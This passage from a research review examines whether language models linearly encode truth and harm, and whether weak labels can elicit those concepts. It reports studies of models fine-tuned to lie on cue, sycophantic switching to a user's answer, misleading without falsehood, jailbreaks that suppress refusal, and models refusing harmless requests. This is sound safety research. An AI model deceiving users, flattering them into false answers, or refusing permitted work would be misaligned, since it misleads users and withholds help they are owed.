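# Linear representations of truth and harm as grounds for eliciting safety traits with weak labels

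## The argument that weak labels need only point at a concept

A small language model labels a few thousand chatbot answers as harmful or harmless and gets about a quarter of them wrong. A developer then trains a much larger model on those labels, with none of the mistakes marked, and tests it on new answers for which correct labels exist. The large model often scores higher than the roughly 75% it would get by copying the small model's judgments, errors included. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, and they call labels from a supervisor that is often wrong "weak labels."

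This matters for AI safety because people may one day be in the small model's position. Developers train today's chat models partly on human judgments of their answers, and those judgments become less reliable as the work gets harder to check. Few reviewers could tell whether a million lines of generated code are safe to run. If large models reliably perform better than the labels they were trained on, poor supervision is less of a problem than it seems.

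One argument for using weak labels is that the large model already picked up a concept of harm during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The labels then only have to single out that concept from everything else the model represents, rather than teach it, and rough labels might be enough for that. Much of the appeal of this elicitation argument comes from research on the internals of language models.

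### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, passing each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. A list of a few thousand numbers is also a point in a space with a few thousand dimensions, so researchers can compare activations geometrically. They give the model many true statements and many false ones, record the activations, and check whether the two sets of points are separated along some line. If they are, that line is a candidate direction for truth.

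The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract one average from another. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation over true statements and μ⁻ is the average over false ones. To classify a new statement with activation x (after centering the data), they computed θ·x, which measures how far along the direction the point lies, and converted the result to a number between 0 and 1. This is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's activations while the model stays frozen. Logistic regression, which adjusts the direction step by step to fit the labels, is the more common method. A property is linearly decodable when a linear probe predicts it on data the probe was not trained on.

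The general idea behind this argument is the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features correspond roughly to directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all do. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work showing that some features need more than one dimension, which casts doubt on the strong version. But the elicitation argument requires only that harm, truth and a few other safety-relevant properties be among the features that have directions.

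Even when a probe's training labels are correct and it predicts them well, it may have found a rival concept, meaning another property encoded in the activations that fits the same labels. In Marks and Tegmark's example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true and also contains two closely associated names. Adding "not" makes the sentence false but leaves the association in place. Some earlier truth probes failed on such sentences.

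### The weak-to-strong experiment

The current elicitation argument comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) built an experiment to stand in for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small pretrained model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples. They trained a large model, the student, on these weak labels alone. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct labels and used its score, the strong ceiling, as an estimate of the best the model can do on the task.

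Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

PGR is 0 for a student no better than its supervisor and 1 for a student that reaches the ceiling. In one of their side experiments, on recognizing objects in photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student was a linear probe on the frozen activations of DINO ViT-B/8, a much better vision model pretrained without class labels. The probe reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9%, the ceiling, when trained on correct labels. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%.

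PGR can mislead when used to compare models. In the same experiment, a second, weaker DINO model reached only 60.7% accuracy from AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was 57.8% because its ceiling was just 63.7%. PGR measures how much of the gap between the weak labeler's accuracy and a model's own ceiling training on the weak labels closes, so a higher PGR doesn't mean that a model is more trustworthy.

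Burns and colleagues ran their main experiments with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language benchmarks, on chess puzzles, and on the human comparisons between responses used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which scores how good a response is. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. Burns and colleagues explained this by arguing that a strong pretrained model should already represent the things that matter for alignment. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to teach a new ability and need only "elicit what the strong model already knows".

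Burns and colleagues describe the strong ceiling as everything the strong model knows about the task. This can overstate what the model had already learned, because training on correct labels can also teach it something new. Where that happens, part of the gap in the PGR formula was never latent knowledge, and labels that only point at a concept would not recover it.

Earlier work explored related ideas. The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about how to train a model to report facts its supervisor cannot see, such as that somebody has tampered with a camera. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for such knowledge in the activations without using labels. In the essay *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth made the pointing argument for human values as a whole, arguing that any good enough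 predictor of the world will contain a model of what people value, so the hard part is picking that model out. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple internal embedding of human values, but only a 10 to 20% chance that, given such an embedding, training on noisy data would latch onto it.

### Four premises

Those two estimates already pull apart two claims that the phrase "the model already knows" runs together. For the harm classifier, the full argument needs four:

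- Encoding: the large model linearly encodes whether an answer is harmful.
- Selection: training on the weak labels picks out that property over its rivals.
- Use: the selected concept then governs what the model does.
- Match: the encoded concept is the one the safety standard asks for.

Encoding has the most direct evidence. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a direction for the harmfulness of a request, and pushing a model's activations along it led the model to treat harmless requests as harmful. A probe that does well on the dataset it was trained on but poorly on differently worded examples, even with correct labels throughout, would be evidence against Encoding. Encoding can also fail partially. On a subset of the OpenAI benchmarks, linear probes with correct labels averaged 72%, while full training with correct labels averaged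 82%, so the final activations did not hold the whole answer in linear form. The broader argument can still hold, because full training can also use information that no linear probe reads, but this makes probe results only a partial guide to what weak labels could elicit.

The selection premise should seem strange at first, because in the opening example the concept of harm agrees with only about 75% of the labels, while the rival concept "what the small model would say" agrees with all of them. The rival therefore fits the labels better, and Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data a student trained this way should imitate its supervisor perfectly, for a PGR of zero. So the argument depends on harm being easier to learn than the supervisor's particular mistakes, and on training stopping before the student learns those mistakes. Wentworth described this as a window in which the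 data is good enough to indicate the right concept but too noisy for the system to model the process that produced it, and conceded that the window may not exist.

There is evidence that the window exists in some settings but not in others. In a test on science questions, Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random, and the student did far better than its labels. When the labels were equally accurate but their errors came from a supervisor that the student could reproduce exactly, the student barely improved on them. They also tried adding a sentence to every prompt that revealed the weak label, which makes imitation trivial, and average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. Encouragingly, their larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than the smaller ones did. But predicting a human rater may be much easier for a language model trained on human text than predicting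 a small model, which would strengthen the rival concept in the settings with the highest stakes.

The same problem can occur without labels. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, from Google DeepMind, reports that in some settings, label-free searches for a model's knowledge found some other prominent feature instead. If students tracked sentiment or the supervisor's habits where these differ from harm, that would be similar evidence against Selection.

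Two pieces of theory help show what Selection requires. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) treat a strong model as a mixture of latent concepts, and treat weak labels as evidence about which concept the supervisor has in mind. In their example, a small model told to talk like a pirate is asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answers in good pirate speech but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. When they put examples like this into the prompt of the stronger GPT-3.5, it adopted the voice and named the right actor, a clear case of pointing. But they also prove, within this framework, that training directly on a biased supervisor's answers passes on some of its errors. After training on the pirate answers, GPT-3.5 could no longer fulfil a request for rhymes that it had managed before. Whether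 weak labels work as a pointer therefore depends partly on how the developer uses them.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) comes closer to framing the argument in terms of directions. It assumes a form of Encoding: pretraining has confined the target direction to a small subspace of the activation space, without fixing the direction itself. It proves that training on the weak model's outputs finds the direction in a number of steps that grows with the dimension of the subspace (roughly as s^(3/2) for s dimensions), not with that of the whole space. In its simulation, with a subspace of 128 dimensions inside 1,024, units that started close enough to the target reached an alignment of about 0.95 out of 1. This supports the claim that weak labels can point at a concept, but the proof requires a supervisor whose own direction is already nearly right, and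 it does not bring the student any closer to the target than the supervisor is. The student outperforms the supervisor because it keeps its other abilities. The theorem does not cover the harder case of a supervisor that is wrong a quarter of the time, in patterned ways.

Use can fail even after Selection has succeeded, because a model that correctly flags harmful answers may still give them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao and colleagues, found that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) weaken the internal signal for refusal while leaving the signal for harmfulness largely in place. The model then complies with a request that its activations represent as harmful. Zhao and colleagues' summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong also describes the reverse, in which a model refuses requests that it internally represents as harmless.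 Evidence against Use would be a model in which a probe reads the concept accurately but changing the concept's direction doesn't affect the output.

Match concerns the standard, and good training cannot fix a mismatch. Suppose a company's policy forbids advice on individual drug doses, however sound, and allows graphic violence in fiction. A general concept of harm learned from the internet could get both wrong. A sign of this would be errors that cluster where the written policy and the ordinary idea of harm disagree. Burns and colleagues' alignment plan assumes something close to Match, that the concepts people care about will be natural ones for future systems, but they do not think this necessarily holds by default.

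Truth also has a Match problem, because truthfulness, which is saying what is true, differs from honesty, which is saying what one believes. A direction that separates true statements about cities from false ones relates primarily to truthfulness. A developer who wanted an honest model could select that direction perfectly and still have the wrong concept wherever the model is mistaken about the world.

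### The puzzle

Safety traits can be hard to recover from weak labels even though models encode concepts such as truth and harmfulness, which suggests that Encoding is not the main obstacle. Marks and Tegmark conclude that large enough models linearly represent the truth of simple factual statements. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to detect unsafe requests about as well as, or better than, a model built for the job. But Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on ChatGPT's preference data, and *Generalizing Trust* (2025) reports no weak-to-strong trend for fairness unless the training adds an explicit fairness term.

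Newer results make the low figures harder to interpret. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) spent a week tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of only 0.23. A team of AI agents working on the same models and data then reached 0.97. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, used an unsupervised truth direction inside the strong model to decide which weak labels to trust. In that setting, the standard methods had elicited far less than the strong model was capable of. But when the researchers applied another of the top methods to a production-scale model, the gain was within the noise. They attributed this to a weak preference signal from the base model, which they suspected they had failed to elicit properly. Preference data is also a poor proxy for safety, since raters reward helpfulness and style along with harmlessness, and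 a low score doesn't show which of these the student failed to learn.

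## Truth as a direction in activation space

Researchers have tested the Encoding premise more thoroughly for truth than for any other concept. Later work supports a narrower claim than the early results suggested. Those results were good enough that people began to speak of "the truth direction," as if each model had exactly one.

### How to find the direction

Logistic regression is trained on statements labelled true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). For each statement's activation x, it computes the probability that the statement is true, p = σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w to reduce the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is large when the probe gives the wrong label a high probability. Most researchers read x from a single layer at the last token of the statement, because by then the model has processed the whole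 sentence.

The w that classifies best may differ from the direction along which the model stores truth. If the statements also vary in topic, and the topic direction isn't at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference from topic. This improves its predictions but makes w a worse estimate of the truth direction. For this reason Marks and Tegmark preferred a probe that uses θ, the difference between the class averages, which they called a mass-mean probe. When the test statements resemble the training statements, they classify with θᵀΣ⁻¹x instead of θᵀx, where Σ is the covariance of the activations around their own class averages. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ restores the tilt that helps classification, while θ is still used on its own in experiments that alter the model's activations.

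Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels. Burns and colleagues introduced it in their 2022 paper on latent knowledge. They took a set of yes-no questions and wrote each one out twice, once answered "Yes" (x⁺) and once answered "No" (x⁻). From each activation they subtracted the average for its group, so that the probe could not simply read off which word came last. They then searched for a probe p that minimizes the average of

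[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left-hand term measures consistency, meaning that if "Yes" is probably true, "No" should probably be false. A probe that output 0.5 for everything would be perfectly consistent, so the right-hand term rewards confidence. The formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true," so the researcher has to work that out separately.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its activations stayed above 82%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that CCS withstands them comes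 largely from UnifiedQA. On GPT-J, the only model with the decoder-only design typical of chat models, CCS reached just 61.7%.

### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements so simple that a model would almost certainly get them right. They filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]," "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'," and "x is larger than y," with numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. They added versions with "not" and "smaller than," and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or." For the false city statements, they chose countries in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They tested three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

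To find where a model might store truth, the researchers ran it on a true statement, that Toronto is in Canada, and then on a false one, that Chicago is in Canada. They copied activations from the first run into the second, one position at a time. Copying the activations around the statement's last word and period moved the model's output toward "TRUE," so they took the activations for their probes from those positions.

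The probes transferred between topics that have little in common. In the two larger models, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations, regardless of the probe-training method. Training on both kinds of comparison helped, probably because a probe then can't rely on a feature that tracks truth for one and falsehood for the other.

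Probes that seem to detect truth might instead detect likely text, since true sentences tend to be likely. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the log probability of a statement correlated with its truth at r = 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words. Negation reverses the relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in," the model gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false, and the correlations for negated statements were −0.63 and −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did well on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on some datasets where likelihood and truth diverge, so the truth probes had found something besides likelihood.

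For the interventions, they showed the model two translations correctly labeled true or false, then a new one followed by "This statement is:". They added the probe direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. In the table, 0 means the intervention had no effect on the model's verdict, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones (or the reverse).

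| Training data (LLaMA-2-13B) | Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 |

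A direction learned from cities therefore changed the model's verdicts on Spanish vocabulary. The methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so accuracy alone would not have revealed how much their causal effects differ. However, the direction for likely text, in the last row, also changed many verdicts, even though it classifies truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because likelihood and truth are so closely correlated for Spanish translations. If so, the intervention test doesn't separate the two concepts nearly as well as the classification test does. Repeating the intervention test on negated statements would be more convincing.

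### Why "not" breaks some probes

Earlier probes had failed on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks on activations from LLaMA 30b, using Azaria and Mitchell's method. The networks scored 81 to 83% on a set of scientific facts that was not in their training data, but 37 to 41% on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and several hundred negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score on negated facts to only 53 to 60%.

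CCS did no better in their tests, at 50 to 57%. In two of the three layers they tested, the probe gave sentences without "not" an average score of at least 0.97 and sentences with "not" an average below 0.04. It had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the consistency and confidence terms just as well as truth does. Subtracting the group averages should have prevented this, but it didn't. Marks and Tegmark used cleaner statements and the larger LLaMA-2 models, and their CCS probes generalized about as well as their mass-mean probes, so the method can work. But in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that CCS and other truth probes on Llama 3.1 got worse when another feature of the data was more salient than truth.

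Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the negation failures. In their account, truth occupies a plane rather than a line. The activation for a statement on some topic is roughly

a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also separates them, but the sign flips when the sentence contains a negation.

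True and false affirmative statements differ along t_G + t_P, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns that direction. True and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. The dot product of the two directions is |t_G|² − |t_P|². The probe therefore ranks negated statements backwards if the polarity-sensitive part, t_P, is longer than t_G, and does no better than chance if they have the same length.

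Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions and used t_G to build a classifier. It was about 94% accurate both on simple statements and on 52 scenarios in which a model, given some context, produces its own lies. An author's summary of *Truth is Universal*, based on an earlier version with slightly different figures, reported accuracies of 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS on these scenarios. In the summary's discussion, Bürger acknowledged that t_G might be a combination of other features, which could vary independently in an untested kind of statement.

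The plane may also be a temporary stage in the model's processing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each explained about a third. By layer 16, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling.

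Their probe results fit the algebra. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. Probes trained on affirmative city statements scored close to 0 on the negated ones between layers 4 and 10, but generalized well in the middle layers. Depth can't fully explain the failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann also saw them using activations from the last few layers of their model. Their probes were nonlinear and their statements were messier, and either could have contributed.

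Negation now seems to be solved for simple sentences in newer models. *Social Priors* (2026) applied Bürger's method to Qwen3-32B, training only on city and translation statements and their negations, and reached an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements. On 200 other statements, the same fixed direction had a median AUROC of 0.96 across 15 models, and fine-tuning did not degrade it. But at a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, it detected only half of what it was meant to detect, which could make it hard to use as an alarm even though it ranks statements very well.

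### More directions, and what they do

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by their effects rather than by averaging activations. They looked for orthogonal vectors v₁ to v_k such that adding any one makes the model answer "Yes" to a false statement and removing it makes the model answer "No" to a true one. They also required that the model's replies to unrelated instructions barely change. The combinations λ₁v₁ + … + λ_k v_k with no negative λ form a cone, and if the cone represents truth, every direction inside it should have these same effects.

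In Qwen2.5-7B, directions sampled from a truth cone of up to five dimensions, the most tested, switched the model's answer 100% of the time. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was 100% for two dimensions but 27.1% for five. The same search found no usable cone for sentiment or toxicity.

These directions control the model's answer, but it is less clear that they represent truth. The search favors any direction that produces "Yes" when added and "No" when removed, and a direction for agreeing with the user would do both. Yu and colleagues found that the effect persisted when they replaced "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false," so it isn't tied to two particular words, but the directions could still represent agreement.

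The paper also reports that every axis of the cone except the first is almost exactly perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, and presents this as evidence of additional structure. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these axes and that direction were around a billionth. Two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so these values probably come from how the search constructed the axes. The paper shows that many directions can change a true/false verdict, but this doesn't show that the model stores truth in five different ways.

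### From simple facts to correct answers

A model can judge all these statements by recalling a fact or two. Poulis and colleagues made them harder without requiring new facts, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes were almost perfect on lists of two cities. On lists of five, a probe trained on five-city lists scored about 0.75, and one trained on two-city lists scored about 0.6. Most of the drop had already appeared at three cities. Arithmetic showed the same pattern, and probes trained on sums with two operations scored about 0.65 on sums with three.

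This may reflect a limit of the model more than a limit of linear probes. A model with 8 billion parameters may not work out the count while reading the sentence, in which case its activations contain no verdict for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues leave the comparison with the model's own performance to future work, and without it the two explanations are hard to separate.

The probes also found quite different directions when the prompt included the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. Probes trained on arithmetic had transferred poorly to facts, but with the question they transferred almost perfectly to simple facts. Training on weak labels usually involves asking the model for a judgment, so the results with the question are probably the better guide to what such training could elicit.

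Detecting errors in a model's own answers is a different problem from detecting falsehood in statements it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues looked for signals in the activations that a model's answer is wrong. These signals failed to transfer between tasks, according to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) found that probe directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular.

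Ying and colleagues argue that the directions appear perpendicular partly because of how their similarity is measured. The activations they studied had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably along fewer than 100, so ordinary cosine similarity mostly compares noise. When they weighted the comparison by how much the test data vary along each direction, it predicted transfer between datasets with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity.

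They tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and judgments of ethical behavior. Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the others, but not to what the paper calls "sycophantic lying", where AUROC was about 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so some direction covers all these cases. This agrees with the finding in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu et al., 2024) that truth probes benefit more from a wider variety of training datasets than from more examples.

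But the existence of such a direction doesn't show that the model has a single general concept of truth. Ying and colleagues raise the possibility that the probe is adding up several narrower directions. In an intervention on a smaller Llama model, most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced it. These effects were tiny, around 5% in relative odds, so they are weak evidence. If the general direction is only a sum, though, weak labels from one domain would probably select that domain's direction, and what the student learns might not generalize to other domains.

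### Whether a probe can read beliefs

Levinstein and Herrmann also raise a conceptual objection that better datasets don't answer. A probe learns to predict labels, and on uncontroversial statements, correct labels fit "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" as well as they fit "true." If the labels contain popular misconceptions, "commonly believed" fits them better than "true" does. Marks and Tegmark accept that their data can't separate these concepts. This is a serious problem for weak labels, because a supervisor's errors may well follow common belief.

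Even a perfectly accurate truth probe might not detect what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. Reversing every tip gives accurate forecasts, but they aren't what the uncle thinks. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information that the model never treats as true. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from the philosopher Harding for an activation pattern to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

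The LLaMA-2 interventions are some evidence that the model uses the pattern, at least when it judges simple statements. They provide very little evidence about whether the pattern can be wrong. Testing this requires statements the model is mistaken about, because a belief probe and a truth probe would give opposite answers on them. Marks and Tegmark chose their statements to avoid such cases. Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs. They think the question is mostly empirical, and that tracking the truth could help a model predict text.

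The closest thing to a test of this used models trained to give wrong answers on cue. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. One model, for example, accepted sums in Bob's prompts if the first digit was one too high. They then trained probes on activations from Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. A probe trained this way could have learned either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same in Alice's prompts.

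In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of answered questions, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. CCS recovered 54% in the easy-to-hard test, but only 15% when trained without labels on all of Alice's and Bob's prompts together.

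These models still had to be able to compute the right answer, because they had to give it to Alice. The researchers could also train each probe on truthful answers from the same model. A developer whose model had learned to lie all the time would have neither advantage. *Did You Lie*, a study of 13 reasoning models trained to lie, found that every detector based on activations or output probabilities performed much worse when the lying came from training rather than from a prompt.

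In other cases, it is unclear whether the model is lying at all. Ying and colleagues built their sycophancy data by asking models science and math questions twice, the second time after a user had claimed expertise and proposed an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But the model might have been persuaded, as a person might be by someone with a PhD in mathematics, and a truth probe could then be right not to flag the answer. A truth probe also isn't designed to catch deception that involves no falsehood, and Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models reliably mislead in this way.

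Only the narrowest notion of truth has solid support. Fairly capable models linearly encode whether a simple factual statement is true, and they use something close to that direction when prompted to judge whether a statement is true. Activations also carry information about whether longer or harder answers are correct, but a probe for one task often fails on another. Nobody has shown that a probe detects what a model believes. The evidence for the Encoding premise is strongest for simple statements, where developers need it least, because weak supervision is meant for hard answers that people can't check.

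## Harm and refusal as several directions

For simple statements, "true" at least has a clear meaning. In research on model internals, "harm" can mean any of four things: that a request is harmful, that a response is harmful, that an act is morally wrong, or that the model will refuse. These usually coincide, so typical examples can't tell them apart. Less typical cases can:

| Case | Harmful request | Harmful response | Morally wrong act | Refusal |
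|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks how to track an ex-partner's phone, and the model declines | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A parent asks for a child's dose of painkiller, and the model gives ten times the right amount | No | Yes | No | No |
| A user asks for a message that invents an illness to get out of helping a friend, and the model writes it | No | No | Yes | No |
| A programmer asks how to kill a Python process, and the model declines | No | No | No | Yes |

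The elicitation argument needs a direction for the specific property that the labels describe. The harm classifier's labels describe answers, but most research on harm directions uses requests. A model's activations could reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones without separating answers that give the right dose from answers that give the wrong one.

### Judging harm and refusing

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness, and used it to predict whether a request was harmful. Zhao and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens added after the instruction.

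At both the end of the instruction and the end of the prompt, harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster, and harmless requests that it accepted formed another. Zhao and colleagues found that at the end of the instruction, the model's mistakes (harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused) were closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to the cluster that matched whether the model went on to accept or refuse them.

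The reversal may also have occurred because the model misjudged these requests by the time it reached the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm and telling the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This paired a judgment of "harmful" with a word of agreement and a judgment of "harmless" with a word that sounds like a refusal. Pushing a harmless request along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly," while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No."

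This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but the result may not hold for every model. A similar test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) changed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The test initially changed 23% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but a repeat that controlled the size of the intervention and compared it with a random direction changed none.

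Zhao and colleagues report that a detector built from the harm signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful requests. The signal also changed little when they fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

Several groups have measured the cosine between the harm and refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues found a value of around 0.1 in Llama 2, and Reblitz-Richardson found 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports a cosine of at most 0.10 in absolute value at every layer of Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. At one middle layer, the cosines for six individual languages ranged from 0.04 to 0.15. The harm direction was nearly the same in every language, with cosines of about 0.90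 between English and the Indian languages.

### What a cosine near zero shows

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A cosine of 0.16 means an angle of about 81 degrees, so moving the activation one unit along either direction moves it only 0.16 units along the other. A probe for one direction therefore responds only weakly to a change along the other.

How surprising a cosine is depends on the cosine unrelated directions would have. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson puts the chance value at 0.012 if all dimensions count equally. When the comparison accounted for how unevenly activations vary across dimensions, 5% of unrelated directions had cosines above 0.070. Just before the model's reply, where activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, the 5% cutoff was 0.41.

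These cutoffs matter when comparing the direction for refusal with the direction for judging an act morally wrong. Just before the reply, the cosine between the two was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B. In a space that narrow, two unrelated directions would have a cosine of 0.10 or less roughly a third of the time, so the OLMo and Llama values show no detectable overlap. This is a weaker result than active separation, which Reblitz-Richardson takes them as a sign of.

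An intervention on OLMo-3 gives more direct evidence. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched requests only within a subspace built from moral stories, fables and ethics questions. As the subspace grew from 1 direction to 16, its share of the swap's effect on moral judgments rose from 5% to 66%, but its share of the effect on refusals never exceeded 27%. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the moral subspace accounted for 79% of the effect on judgments and 85% on refusals. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs of requests, and a confidence interval for the difference between refusals and judgments included zero. Moral wrongness and refusal may be separate in some models and closely linked in others.

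High cosines can mislead as well. Suppose that an activation is

x = H h + R r + noise

where H is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, R is 1 if the model will refuse and 0 otherwise, and h and r are perpendicular and equally long. Half the requests are harmful, and the model refuses 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one gives h + 0.8r, because the two groups also differ in how often the model refuses. Subtracting the average for accepted requests from the average for refused ones gives r + 0.8h. The cosine between these estimates is about 0.98, although the true directions are perpendicular.

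This may be what happened in GPT-OSS, where Reblitz-Richardson built both directions at the end of the instruction from largely overlapping examples. The cosine was 0.977, but Reblitz-Richardson gives it little weight for that reason. Scaling can also distort cosines. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared a model's harm direction with those of its successors and got raw cosines from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts were left out. A few coordinates with very large values dominated the result.

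The low harm–refusal cosines mostly compare directions taken from different positions in the text. A model might encode the same property differently at the end of an instruction and at the start of a reply, which would also produce a low cosine. The question-and-answer test is therefore better evidence that harm and refusal are different concepts.

Perpendicular directions can still be causally connected, because a layer can read a signal along one direction and write its output along another. Kompella and Mahajan added Sarvam's harm direction to its activations at every step of a reply. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, and only 4% of the benign ones. A random direction of the same size had about a fifth of the effect. When they added the harm direction in a single pass, its effect disappeared before the final layer. In this model, judging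 harm helps cause refusal, even though the harm and refusal directions are almost perpendicular.

### Refusal in more than one dimension

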